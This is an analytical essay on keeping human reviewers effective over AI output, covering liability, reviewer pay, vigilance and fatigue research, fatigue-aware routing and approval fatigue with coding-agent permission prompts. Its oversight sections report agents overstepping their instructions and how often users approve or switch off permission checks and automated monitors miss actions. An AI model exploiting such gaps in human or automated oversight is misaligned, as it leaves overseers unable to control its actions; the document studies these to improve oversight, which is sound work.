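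In an example of their model, an engineer can earn $100 by going ahead with a design, but one design in five is dangerous and would do $1,000 of harm. An AI recommends whether to proceed. When it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. Checking costs the engineer $5 and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations. An engineer who is liable, and has no reputation to lose, will check a favourable recommendation if the AI is free of hallucination between about 14 and 90 per cent of the time. If the AI is less reliable than that, the engineer won't go ahead at all, and if it is more reliable, the engineer will go ahead without checking.

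Here the engineer stops checking at the right point, because above 90 per cent a check would cost more than it saved. Under developer liability, the same engineer would never check and would follow every favourable recommendation. Damage to the engineer's reputation could restore some caution, but only if it cost more than $500 for each harmful design. The expected loss from going ahead without checking would then exceed the $100 gain.

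Operator liability, however, gives developers no reason to invest in accuracy. Developers don't have to pay for harm, and users won't pay extra for an investment they cannot see. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is desirable only where it leads users to check. Once the AI is so accurate that users would stop checking anyway, making the developer liable can improve its accuracy further. De Chiara and colleagues also consider exempting users who check from liability, but courts would then need a way to verify that the check took place.

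European law leans towards holding the producer liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have introduced a presumption of fault for operators over a broad range of damage, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. Even where an operator is liable, it is often a company that employs the reviewer. The company must then find a way to pass its incentive to check on to the reviewer, which brings back the problem of pay.

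### Misjudging the AI

In the small model, reviewers base their effort on the error rate they believe to be true. If the company offers $25 per correct answer because p is 2 per cent, a reviewer who thinks p is 1 per cent chooses an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Qi and Wang's *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines such mistakes in a model where people save time instead of effort. A worker spends a fixed time setting up each project, lets the AI attempt it, then decides how long to review and correct the result. Longer reviews raise the chance of success but leave time for fewer projects. A better AI always benefits a worker who judges it correctly, but a worker who overrates it may cut reviews so much that the total number of successful projects falls.

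Under their formulas, a worker who overestimates an AI can complete fewer successful projects with it than without it. Suppose that setting up a project takes one hour and that an hour of review corrects 63 per cent of failures. Without AI, a worker who divides the time well completes about 31.8 successful projects in 100 hours. The worker then gets an AI that succeeds on 29 per cent of projects, but the worker believes the figure is 50 per cent. If that were true, it would be best to skip reviews and start more projects, so the worker does this and completes 29. A worker with an accurate view of the same AI would complete about 38.2.

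Underrating the AI does much less damage in this example. A worker who thinks it succeeds only 16 per cent of the time reviews for longer than necessary, but still completes about 37.5 projects. Qi and Wang find more generally that underrating the AI slows the gains from better systems, while overrating it can reverse those gains over some range. They suggest that experience may not correct such mistakes, because people use one system for many different tasks, new versions arrive often, and people typically find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its recommendation.

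### Who checks and who stops

Reviewers also differ in how good they are at checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker gains from success and loses from failure, but the institution that employs them has more at stake. Workers differ in how much effort they need to do the task themselves and in how many errors they find for a given amount of checking.

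In the small model, the first moment of checking takes almost no effort, so reviewers always check a little. Huang and colleagues allow even the first bit to take noticeable effort, such as opening the source documents. A worker then stops checking once the AI passes a certain accuracy. With their illustrative values for the benefits and effort of checking, a moderately skilled checker catches about 40 per cent of errors when the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, and stops checking once the AI is right more than 87.5 per cent of the time. Better checkers keep checking at higher levels of AI accuracy because they find more errors per minute.

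Workers can switch abruptly from doing the task by hand to handing it over to the AI. Suppose a worker does the task quickly, succeeds 75 per cent of the time and is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes. With the same illustrative values, this worker does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time. When the AI improves to 67 per cent, the effort saved just outweighs the lower chance of success. The worker then hands over every task without checking, and the institution's success rate falls from 75 to 67 per cent.

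Improving workers' skill at checking can also lower the quality of their work at first, because someone who becomes a little better at it may start giving tasks to the AI before their checks are good enough to make up for its errors. Huang and colleagues find that when the institution can observe checking, paying for it directly makes more workers check and reduces the range of cases in which AI lowers the quality of their work. But an institution that can observe checking has already solved much of the problem that Bastani and Cachon describe.

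To show how the model could use real data, Huang and colleagues take one clinician from a study of chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone and 15 right with the AI, which got 14 right by itself. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case on average. This fits the pattern of saving effort and missing errors, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they present it only as an illustration.

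### When checking is worth buying

The errors must also be expensive enough to justify the pay. If each missed error costs the company $1,000, checking at e = 0.5 saves $50 a case when p is 10 per cent and $5 when p is 1 per cent. With a reward for each correct answer, the company would pay $4.75 a case to save the $50, which is worthwhile, but $49.75 to save the $5, which is not.

The company can choose other levels of effort, but under this kind of pay it should nearly always buy complete checking or none. Complete checking requires a reward of 1/p dollars, which is also the cost per case because every final answer is then correct. Without checking, the company loses an average of 1,000p dollars a case.

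| AI error rate | Pay for complete checking | Loss without checking | Company's lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | $10, by checking |
| 5% | $20 | $50 | $20, by checking |
| 2% | $50 | $20 | $20, by automating |
| 1% | $100 | $10 | $10, by automating |

A company that replaced the 10 per cent AI with the 2 per cent one would double its costs, from $10 a case to $20. It would do better to keep the worse AI until it could get one that erred on less than 1 per cent of cases.

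According to the Wharton initiative's account of Bastani and Cachon's research, companies may respond by relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures, by limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, or by choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about AI design. When an organisation wants a person to put effort into learning which choice is best, it is more likely to give that person the decision and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

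However, the case for a worse AI depends on the table's assumption that complete checking catches every error. If checking missed one error in ten, the 10 per cent AI would cost the company about $11 a case in pay and $10 in missed errors. The total of $21 is slightly more than the cost of automating with the 2 per cent AI.

Whether a company should automate also depends on how it pays its reviewers. At an error rate of 1 per cent, complete checking takes 50 cents' worth of effort and prevents $10 of losses, so abandoning it is wasteful. The company abandons it only because it would have to pay reviewers $100 to do it. A bonus for a perfect batch would prevent half of those losses for about 50 cents a case, plus the cost of finding out whether the answers were right. A company that can offer such a bonus should therefore keep its reviewers at some error rates where a company that pays by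 the answer should automate.

A more promising option is an AI whose failures are predictable. At the photograph company, 15 of the day's 20 errors are among the 100 photographs on which the AI is least confident. If reviewers see only those photographs, their error rate is 15 per cent and e = 0.5 costs about $3.08 a case. The company then spends about $308 a day and catches 7.5 errors, whereas having reviewers check everything costs $24,750 a day and catches ten. If all 20 errors fell among those 100 photographs, the company would catch ten for $225 a day, with no change in the AI's overall accuracy.

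The economic argument gives another reason for the routing that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, which is that it makes each check cheaper to motivate. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* quotes Cachon on the related skill of "knowing when to let AI take the task, and when to step in". Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the small model, a tool that halved the cost of every level of effort would halve the reward needed to sustain it.

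### Where the law requires human oversight

Some organisations cannot legally remove the human reviewer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

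These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the postponement that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Article also has no rules on how to pay the people who oversee a system. In the small model, a company could appoint a competent reviewer with full authority to override the AI, pay a flat wage, and get no checking. The Wharton initiative warns that requiring a human in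 the loop without rethinking pay and accountability can create "the illusion of control".

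## The view that attention runs out and queries must be rationed

If reviewers miss errors mostly through involuntary lapses, each query uses some of the reviewer's limited attention. The designer then has to ration queries, however well the reviewer is paid.

### The vigilance decrement

Psychologists began to study such lapses during the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his clock test, people watched a hand move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. The test lasted about two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long. By the end of the first half-hour they were already detecting fewer double steps, a decline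 called the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on how people's performance declines when they have to keep watching for signals. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. These results are hard to explain in purely economic terms, since a telephone call doesn't change what a watcher gains by catching a signal.

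Researchers agree that detection declines, but they have argued for decades about why. Signal detection theory offers two possible causes. One is a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. The other is a stricter criterion, meaning the person needs stronger evidence before reporting a target. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as correct detections.

Reviews in the 1970s found that a stricter criterion usually explained most of the decline. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged this finding, partly because false alarms are very rare in many of the experiments and partly because people may stop watching for a while.

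The best evidence that people lose attention involuntarily comes from a 1963 experiment by Jane Mackworth and Taylor. Sensitivity fell over time even when people knew how the signals were distributed and didn't have to guess how common they were. It also fell when they had to choose an answer every time, so a growing reluctance to report can't explain the drop. However, the signals in such experiments are brief, and a person reviewing an X-ray or a command can look for as long as they like, so the results may not carry over fully.

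### Why people miss rare targets

In a related problem, people searching images that stay on the screen miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. It matters a good deal in breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

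*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (a large shift in criterion, 1.80 on a standardised scale), but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects (sensitivity) did not reliably change.

Some of this caution is sensible. Let f be the share of images that contain a target. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, a person should report a target when the evidence favours it by more than

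((1 − f)/f) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this threshold is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when 1 per cent do, so a stricter criterion is correct when targets are rare. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1 per cent should be only 1, and someone who demands much stronger evidence will miss too many targets.

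Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. It was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, since they are then repeatedly reminded how rare targets are. Few reviewers get such feedback at work, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. More than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

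The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove, but people have some control over it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation helps. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that higher rewards for rare targets also help, though rarity had more influence than reward. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Planting threats in airport baggage similarly makes targets more frequent.

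The two effects give a designer different reasons to send fewer harmless cases. Each harmless case takes time and attention, and it also makes errors a smaller share of the queue. Sending the photograph company's reviewer only the doubtful labels would help with both problems.

### What one more query costs

If reviewers tire, a routing rule has to count the effect of each query on every later case.

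Suppose a reviewer gets 95 per cent of cases right at the start of the day, and this accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points with each query. The company plans to send 100 cases. Before the first of them, another case arrives on which the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Sending it to the reviewer gains five percentage points on that case but loses ten in total on the others, because it pushes each of the 100 one place back and lowers the reviewer's accuracy on it by 0.1 points. The company should therefore leave the case with the AI.

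If accuracy depends only on the number of earlier queries, adding a case anywhere in the day has the same effect as adding it at the end, when the reviewer is right 85 per cent of the time. The designer should therefore compare the AI's accuracy with the reviewer's accuracy at the end of the queue.

### Fatigue-aware routing

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* builds this cost into a routing method called FALCON. It assumes that reviewers warm up, reach a peak and then decline. If n is the number of queries so far in a session, accuracy during the warm-up is

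w(n) = start + (peak − start) × (n/n₁)²,

where n₁ is the query at which accuracy peaks. After that it is

w(n) = floor + (peak − floor)/(1 + exp(s(n − n₂))),

where n₂ marks the middle of the decline and s sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90 per cent, peaks at 100 and has a floor of 70. In a session of 200 cases, that reviewer peaks after 10 queries, is still at about 98 per cent after 50, and then drops to 85 per cent after 75 and 72 per cent after 100. If the AI would get 80 per cent of the next-hardest cases right, the designer should stop at about 82 queries.

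FALCON learns its routing rule by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the software receives the case and the number of queries so far, then assigns the case to the AI or the person. Training rewards each correct final answer and penalizes the software if the person's share of the work falls outside a set range. Cases that the AI decides don't add to the person's fatigue, which resets with each new session. Training uses many fatigue curves so that the rule can work with a reviewer whose curve is unknown.

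The table compares FALCON with the best of four methods that ignore fatigue, on a standard set of small photographs. The figures are accuracies averaged over every possible division of the work, from all human to all AI. Each method was tested on the same fatigue pattern it was trained on.

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best method that ignores fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 79.6% | 78.8% |
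| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON also came first on all four image collections in the main tests, by between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points.

These comparisons used a simulated reviewer, and the formula that set the reviewer's accuracy ignored the difficulty of the case. For a fixed number of queries per session, such a reviewer gets the same number right on average, whichever cases they receive and whenever they receive them. So when FALCON and another method send the same number of cases, FALCON's advantage must come mostly from leaving the AI with cases it gets right, not from better timing. The other methods may choose cases less well because they learn from the reviewer's answers without knowing which ones the reviewer gave when tired.

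The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session. In practice, a reviewer who receives only hard cases may tire sooner. The paper comes closest to real fatigue when it draws on a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. FALCON still did best when the simulated reviewer followed that decline, but the images were colon slides rather than mammograms, and the answers were simulated.

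### How many actions to escalate

The user of an AI agent faces the same problem when the agent keeps asking for approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, escalates those above a threshold to a person and lets the rest go ahead.

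The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With C = 25, the chance is 50 per cent at the 50th review and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
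|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore follows an inverted U, rising with the share of actions escalated and then falling. Turan states that this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. It also depends on how well the guard identifies dangerous actions. If the guard's scores were no better than chance, a reviewer would still have at least a 20 per cent chance of catching any dangerous action escalated, so escalating everything would be safest. Escalating less is safer only if the actions the guard lets through are mostly harmless.

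Reviewers also miss dangerous commands when they are fresh. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. If everyone had stayed that alert, the overall refusal rate would have been only about three percentage points higher. Tiredness built up during the session therefore did not cause most of the misses, though the testers may have brought habits from approving prompts elsewhere. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

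### Approval fatigue in practice

Anthropic said in an engineering post that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported a figure of 97 per cent. Its later data on settings show that many users also avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

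OpenAI's experience with its coding agent, Codex, is similar. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of the company's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". They name reviewer fatigue as a risk of frequent prompts, but don't report how often people approve them. Prompting users too often may therefore reduce oversight, because users turn the prompts off.

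OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, now ration queries by having an AI check actions first. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After the seven rejections, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak, 2026) reports that about 7 per cent of chats using Cursor's similar system interrupt the user at least once.

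None of these publications measures whether people review the remaining prompts more carefully, which the case for rationing predicts. The automated checks also make mistakes. In its earlier post, Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

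Counting prompts also ignores how much attention each one needs. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question. Checking their work would mean reading 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on its routine work. One agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its answer was close enough to pass, but a researcher who checked its steps found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. For another task, the same researcher relied on a simple plot of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so the researcher could see at a glance that something had gone wrong,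 although labels shifted by a single video frame would still look plausible. With plots like this, designers can reduce the attention each query takes as well as the number of queries.

### Telling a tired reviewer from one who is saving effort

The main objection to this view is that the data can look the same whether reviewers are tired or saving effort, as with Anthropic's testers. Another possibility in that experiment is that the testers who had answered 50 prompts had clicked quickly from the start.

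False alarms don't settle the matter either. Someone who has stopped looking reports nothing, so their correct detections and false alarms both fall. Klein and Feltmate point out that this pattern is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Eye-tracking helps a little more. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. This shows that they end the search early, but not whether they chose to.

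A better test is to change one possible cause at a time.

| Change | If reviewers are tired | If reviewers are saving effort |
|---|---|---|
| Give a break and then send similar cases | They catch more errors | Little changes |
| Raise the reward late in the session | Little changes | They catch more errors |
| State the true error rate at the start | They still get worse | They check at a steady level |

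The last change matters because a run of harmless cases would no longer teach reviewers anything about how common errors are.

Both explanations may be true, since tiredness can raise the cost of effort. In the small model, doubling that cost halves the effort a reviewer chooses, from pR to pR/2. If both are true, a break and a higher reward would each help, and the designer could compare what they cost per extra error caught.

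A researcher could adapt Anthropic's experiment to test whether attention runs out. After 50 harmless prompts, one group would carry on, a second would take a ten-minute break, and a third would be offered a higher reward for catching a dangerous command. All testers would need to know from the start that rewards change at random, or they would take the higher reward as a sign that a dangerous command was coming soon. With about 110 testers in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 5 to 17 per cent.

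## Whether knowing that a case was sent for review makes reviewers more careful

A reviewer who expects few errors may still check a case carefully if there is reason to suspect it. The fact that the case was sent for review can be such a reason, since a good routing rule sends mostly doubtful cases. This works only if the reviewer knows roughly how the rule operates and responds by checking more carefully.

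### What a query tells the reviewer

Suppose the photograph company improves its routing rule. The AI still gets 20 of 1,000 labels wrong, but the rule now sends only 50 photographs to the reviewer, and 15 of those have wrong labels. Bayes' rule gives the error rate among the photographs sent:

P(error | sent) = P(sent | error) × P(error)/P(sent) = 0.75 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.30.

The error rate among the other 950 photographs is about 0.5 per cent (5 in 950). In the small model, a reviewer's effort equals the error rate times the reward. If each correct answer earns $1, a reviewer chooses an effort of 0.30 on a photograph they know the rule has sent, 0.005 on one they know the AI would have kept, and 0.02 if they don't know how photographs reach the queue.

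Many companies also want random audits of the cases the AI keeps. Suppose the company adds 50 random photographs from the other 950 to the queue without marking them. The queue now holds 100 photographs with about 15.3 errors, so the expected error rate and the reviewer's effort both fall to about 15 per cent. The reviewer now catches about 2.3 of the 15 errors in the originally routed photographs each day, instead of 4.5.

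In return, the company learns about mistakes the AI makes when it is confident, which the routing rule cannot find. Over 200 working days, the audits would cover 10,000 photographs, including about 53 that the AI got wrong. At an effort of 0.15, the reviewer would catch about eight of these errors, and the company could estimate the total number if it knew what share the reviewer catches. If the screen labeled the audits, effort would drop to 0.005 and the reviewer would probably catch none.

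The company could restore an effort of 0.30 across the mixed queue by raising the reward to $1.97, which would cost about $136 more a day. To get the same effort on 50 audits that the reviewer could recognise, it would have to pay $57 per correct answer, or about $2,840 a day. Unmarked audits are much cheaper because the reviewer can't tell which photographs are safe to skip.

Effort may not fall as smoothly as it does in the small model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed another model's drafts after learning what share of them contained errors. It could look up to nine facts per draft, enough to cover every line. In 96 per cent of 120 reviews it looked up either none or all nine, and it switched from none to all nine at an error rate somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent. A reviewer like this would check every photograph in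 a queue with a 15 per cent error rate, and the company could add nearly 280 unmarked audits before the rate fell below 5 per cent.

The experiment doesn't test people, and the paper warns against applying its results directly to them. But people may have a threshold too, like the workers in Huang and colleagues' model.

These calculations also assume that the reviewer sees the AI's label and can copy it. If the system hides the label, the reviewer mainly learns from a deferral notice that the case is hard, and it is less obvious how they should respond. Suppose a reviewer labels 95 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly at a glance and 96 per cent after a long look. If the figures for deferred photographs are 55 and 65 per cent, a long look is ten times as valuable for those photographs. But if a long look raises the figure only from 55 to 56 per cent, it helps no more than it does with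 ordinary photographs, so the notice gives the reviewer no reason to spend more time.

### Experiments with deferral notices

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested notices that a case had been sent for review, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people recruited online to say whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80, and its guesses were right for 40 of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions.

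| What the participant saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
| Deferral notice and the AI's prediction | about 59% |
| Neither | 58.4% |
| The AI's prediction only | about 57% |

The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The notice by itself raised accuracy by a statistically significant 3.5 percentage points. The practical gain would be small, because the AI deferred on only 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. On those, 3.5 points would mean about 45 more correct answers.

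Bondi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that participants took the notice as a sign that a case was difficult and concentrated harder. They recommend that later studies record how long people take. Everyone received a flat £7, so participants had no financial incentive to work harder.

The 3.5 points may have another explanation. Participants knew that the AI deferred on some photographs, but nobody told them that it had deferred on all of these. They may have assumed that a photograph without a notice was easy, and looked at it less closely than they would have without an AI. In that case the figure would partly reflect carelessness on the unmarked photographs, and would overstate what the notice added.

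Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy because, compared with no message, a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by only 5.1. Photographs that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for people too. Where the AI was right, most participants already agreed with it, which left less room for improvement.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, offer a rule for deciding when to show such information. Let r₀(x) be the chance that a person gets case x wrong without it and r₁(x) the chance that they get it wrong with it. The value of showing it is

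r₀(x) − r₁(x),

and the system should show it where this value is positive and, if it can only do so for some cases, where it is highest. With the figures from the Serengeti experiment, showing a prediction would help on average only if the AI were right on more than 63 per cent of deferred photographs. On the full set of deferred test photographs it was right on 57.7 per cent.

In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues compared their rule with letting participants choose when to see an AI's prediction. The rule did better or about as well, depending on the task. Their analysis suggests that people may follow a prediction less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

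The form of the prediction may also matter. Participants in the Serengeti experiment saw a definite statement, such as "no animal present". The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw a probability instead, which made no clear difference on uncertain cases.

### When the AI defers on part of a case

Doctors responded less well to deferral notices. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have none, some or all of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each condition has its own treatment, so clinicians must make three treatment decisions in every case.

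The clinicians judged three cases before hearing about the AI, and then six with its help. A random 125 of them saw all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the system hid the predictions most likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you". About nine in ten of the hidden predictions were wrong. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only decisions for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

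| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad predictions. The rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 per cent was statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 62 to 55 per cent, which was not a significant change, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that accuracy had recovered.

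The notice made cases seem harder. On a four-point scale, average difficulty ratings rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with deferral. If the clinicians also concentrated harder, the extra effort didn't improve their decisions.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that they understood what a deferral meant. Or the conditions for which the AI did show a score may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely. The first explanation doesn't fit well with the rate of unneeded treatments, which stayed at about 40 per cent. A clinician who reads a deferral as "no disease" should give fewer of those too. The second explanation seems more plausible to me for a patient with two conditions, but the study doesn't test it.

 

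If the AI gives a breathless patient a high score for pneumonia and defers to the clinician on heart failure, the clinician already has one explanation for the breathlessness and may not look for another.

The two studies differ in ways that could account for their results. In the Serengeti experiment, participants answered one question per photograph, and when they saw only the notice, they had no other information from the AI to distract them. The clinicians had three linked questions and saw the AI's answers to some of them. They were also professionals with their own habits, while the Serengeti participants were mostly novices. The clinicians' baseline was cleaner, because it came from cases they judged before they knew there would be an AI.

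Experience with decision-support tools may help. When the AI deferred, missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Neither study paid people for accuracy, so neither tests the small model's prediction that a reviewer with something to gain will check a suspicious case more carefully. An experiment could test this by paying for correct answers, randomly varying whether reviewers see a notice that a case was sent for review, and recording how long they spend on each case. It could also vary whether the AI defers on a whole case or only part of it.

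### Other evidence on warnings

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI delegated some cases to people. The delegation improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it, so the benefit seems to have come from giving them suitable cases.

A warning also doesn't make a case any easier. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), experts checked statements about non-disclosure agreements after a warning that the AI had most likely mislabelled them. They scored 34.2 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. A designer who compares reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases with their accuracy on other cases could therefore blame carelessness for errors caused by the difficulty of the cases.

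Even so, the experts were worth consulting. The AI mislabelled 237 of 2,091 test cases. The paper estimates that a perfect routing rule, which would send the experts only those cases, would raise the score from 88.7 per cent for the AI alone to 92.6 per cent for the AI and experts combined. The experts would need 14 hours to review those cases, compared with 123 hours to review all of them.

Visual search studies give mixed evidence on whether people act on a stated error rate. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, report that symbols showing people how likely a target was in the next image had only weak effects in earlier studies, whereas feedback after each image had strong effects. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* notes that people relied more on their overall experience than on such cues, but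 describes the evidence as inconclusive.

Other studies found that instructions alone can strongly affect how people search. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites experiments in which merely telling people that targets would be rare produced the low-prevalence effect. *Great expectations* found that small differences in the initial instructions had a major effect when people received no feedback. Reviewers seldom get feedback at work, so what a company tells them at the start may have a lasting effect on how they search.

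Godwin and colleagues also tested whether people can hold two expectations at once. Sixteen participants searched for a letter T in displays that alternated between a 95 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of containing one. They were less likely to recognise a T on the low-chance displays, even when they had looked straight at it. The effect was about twice as large when the rare T had its own colour, so that participants seldom saw a T of that colour. If this carries over to reviewing, a notice to expect errors won't give reviewers practice in recognising errors they rarely meet.

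### When reviewers can foresee the questions

If a routing rule selects parts of a case, reviewers may also learn which parts it never selects. Under the rule Tan and colleagues tested, a reviewer asked about the same three of ten aspects for every paper could ignore the other seven.

Economists call this a multitask problem. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) traces the standard model to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can't measure them all equally well. In schools, for example, policymakers see test scores but not students' effort or true skills, as *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) points out. Rewarding the scores may therefore draw effort away from what the tests don't measure.

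A small example shows when this happens. Let a be a reviewer's effort on the aspects the system asks about and b the effort on the others. The reviewer's cost is

a²/2 + b²/2 + kab,

where k is positive if work on one makes work on the other more tiring. The reviewer takes some pride in both, worth g per unit of effort, and earns R per unit on the aspects the system asks about. The best choice of b is then

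b = (g(1 − k) − kR)/(1 − k²),

as long as this isn't negative. With g = 0.30, k = 0.5 and no reward, the reviewer puts an effort of 0.2 into each. A reward of 30 cents raises a to 0.6 and reduces b to zero. The reward has added 0.4 of one kind of effort and removed 0.2 of the other, so it does more harm than good if the neglected work is more than twice as valuable. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be better than a reward in such cases.

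If k is negative, work on one aspect makes the other easier, and the same reward increases work on both. Both cases probably occur in peer review. Tan and colleagues observe that the effort of reading a paper is largely fixed, while forming and writing judgments takes longer with every aspect. Someone who has read a paper closely to judge its rigour may notice a problem with reproducibility with little extra effort, but is less likely to compare the paper with related work.

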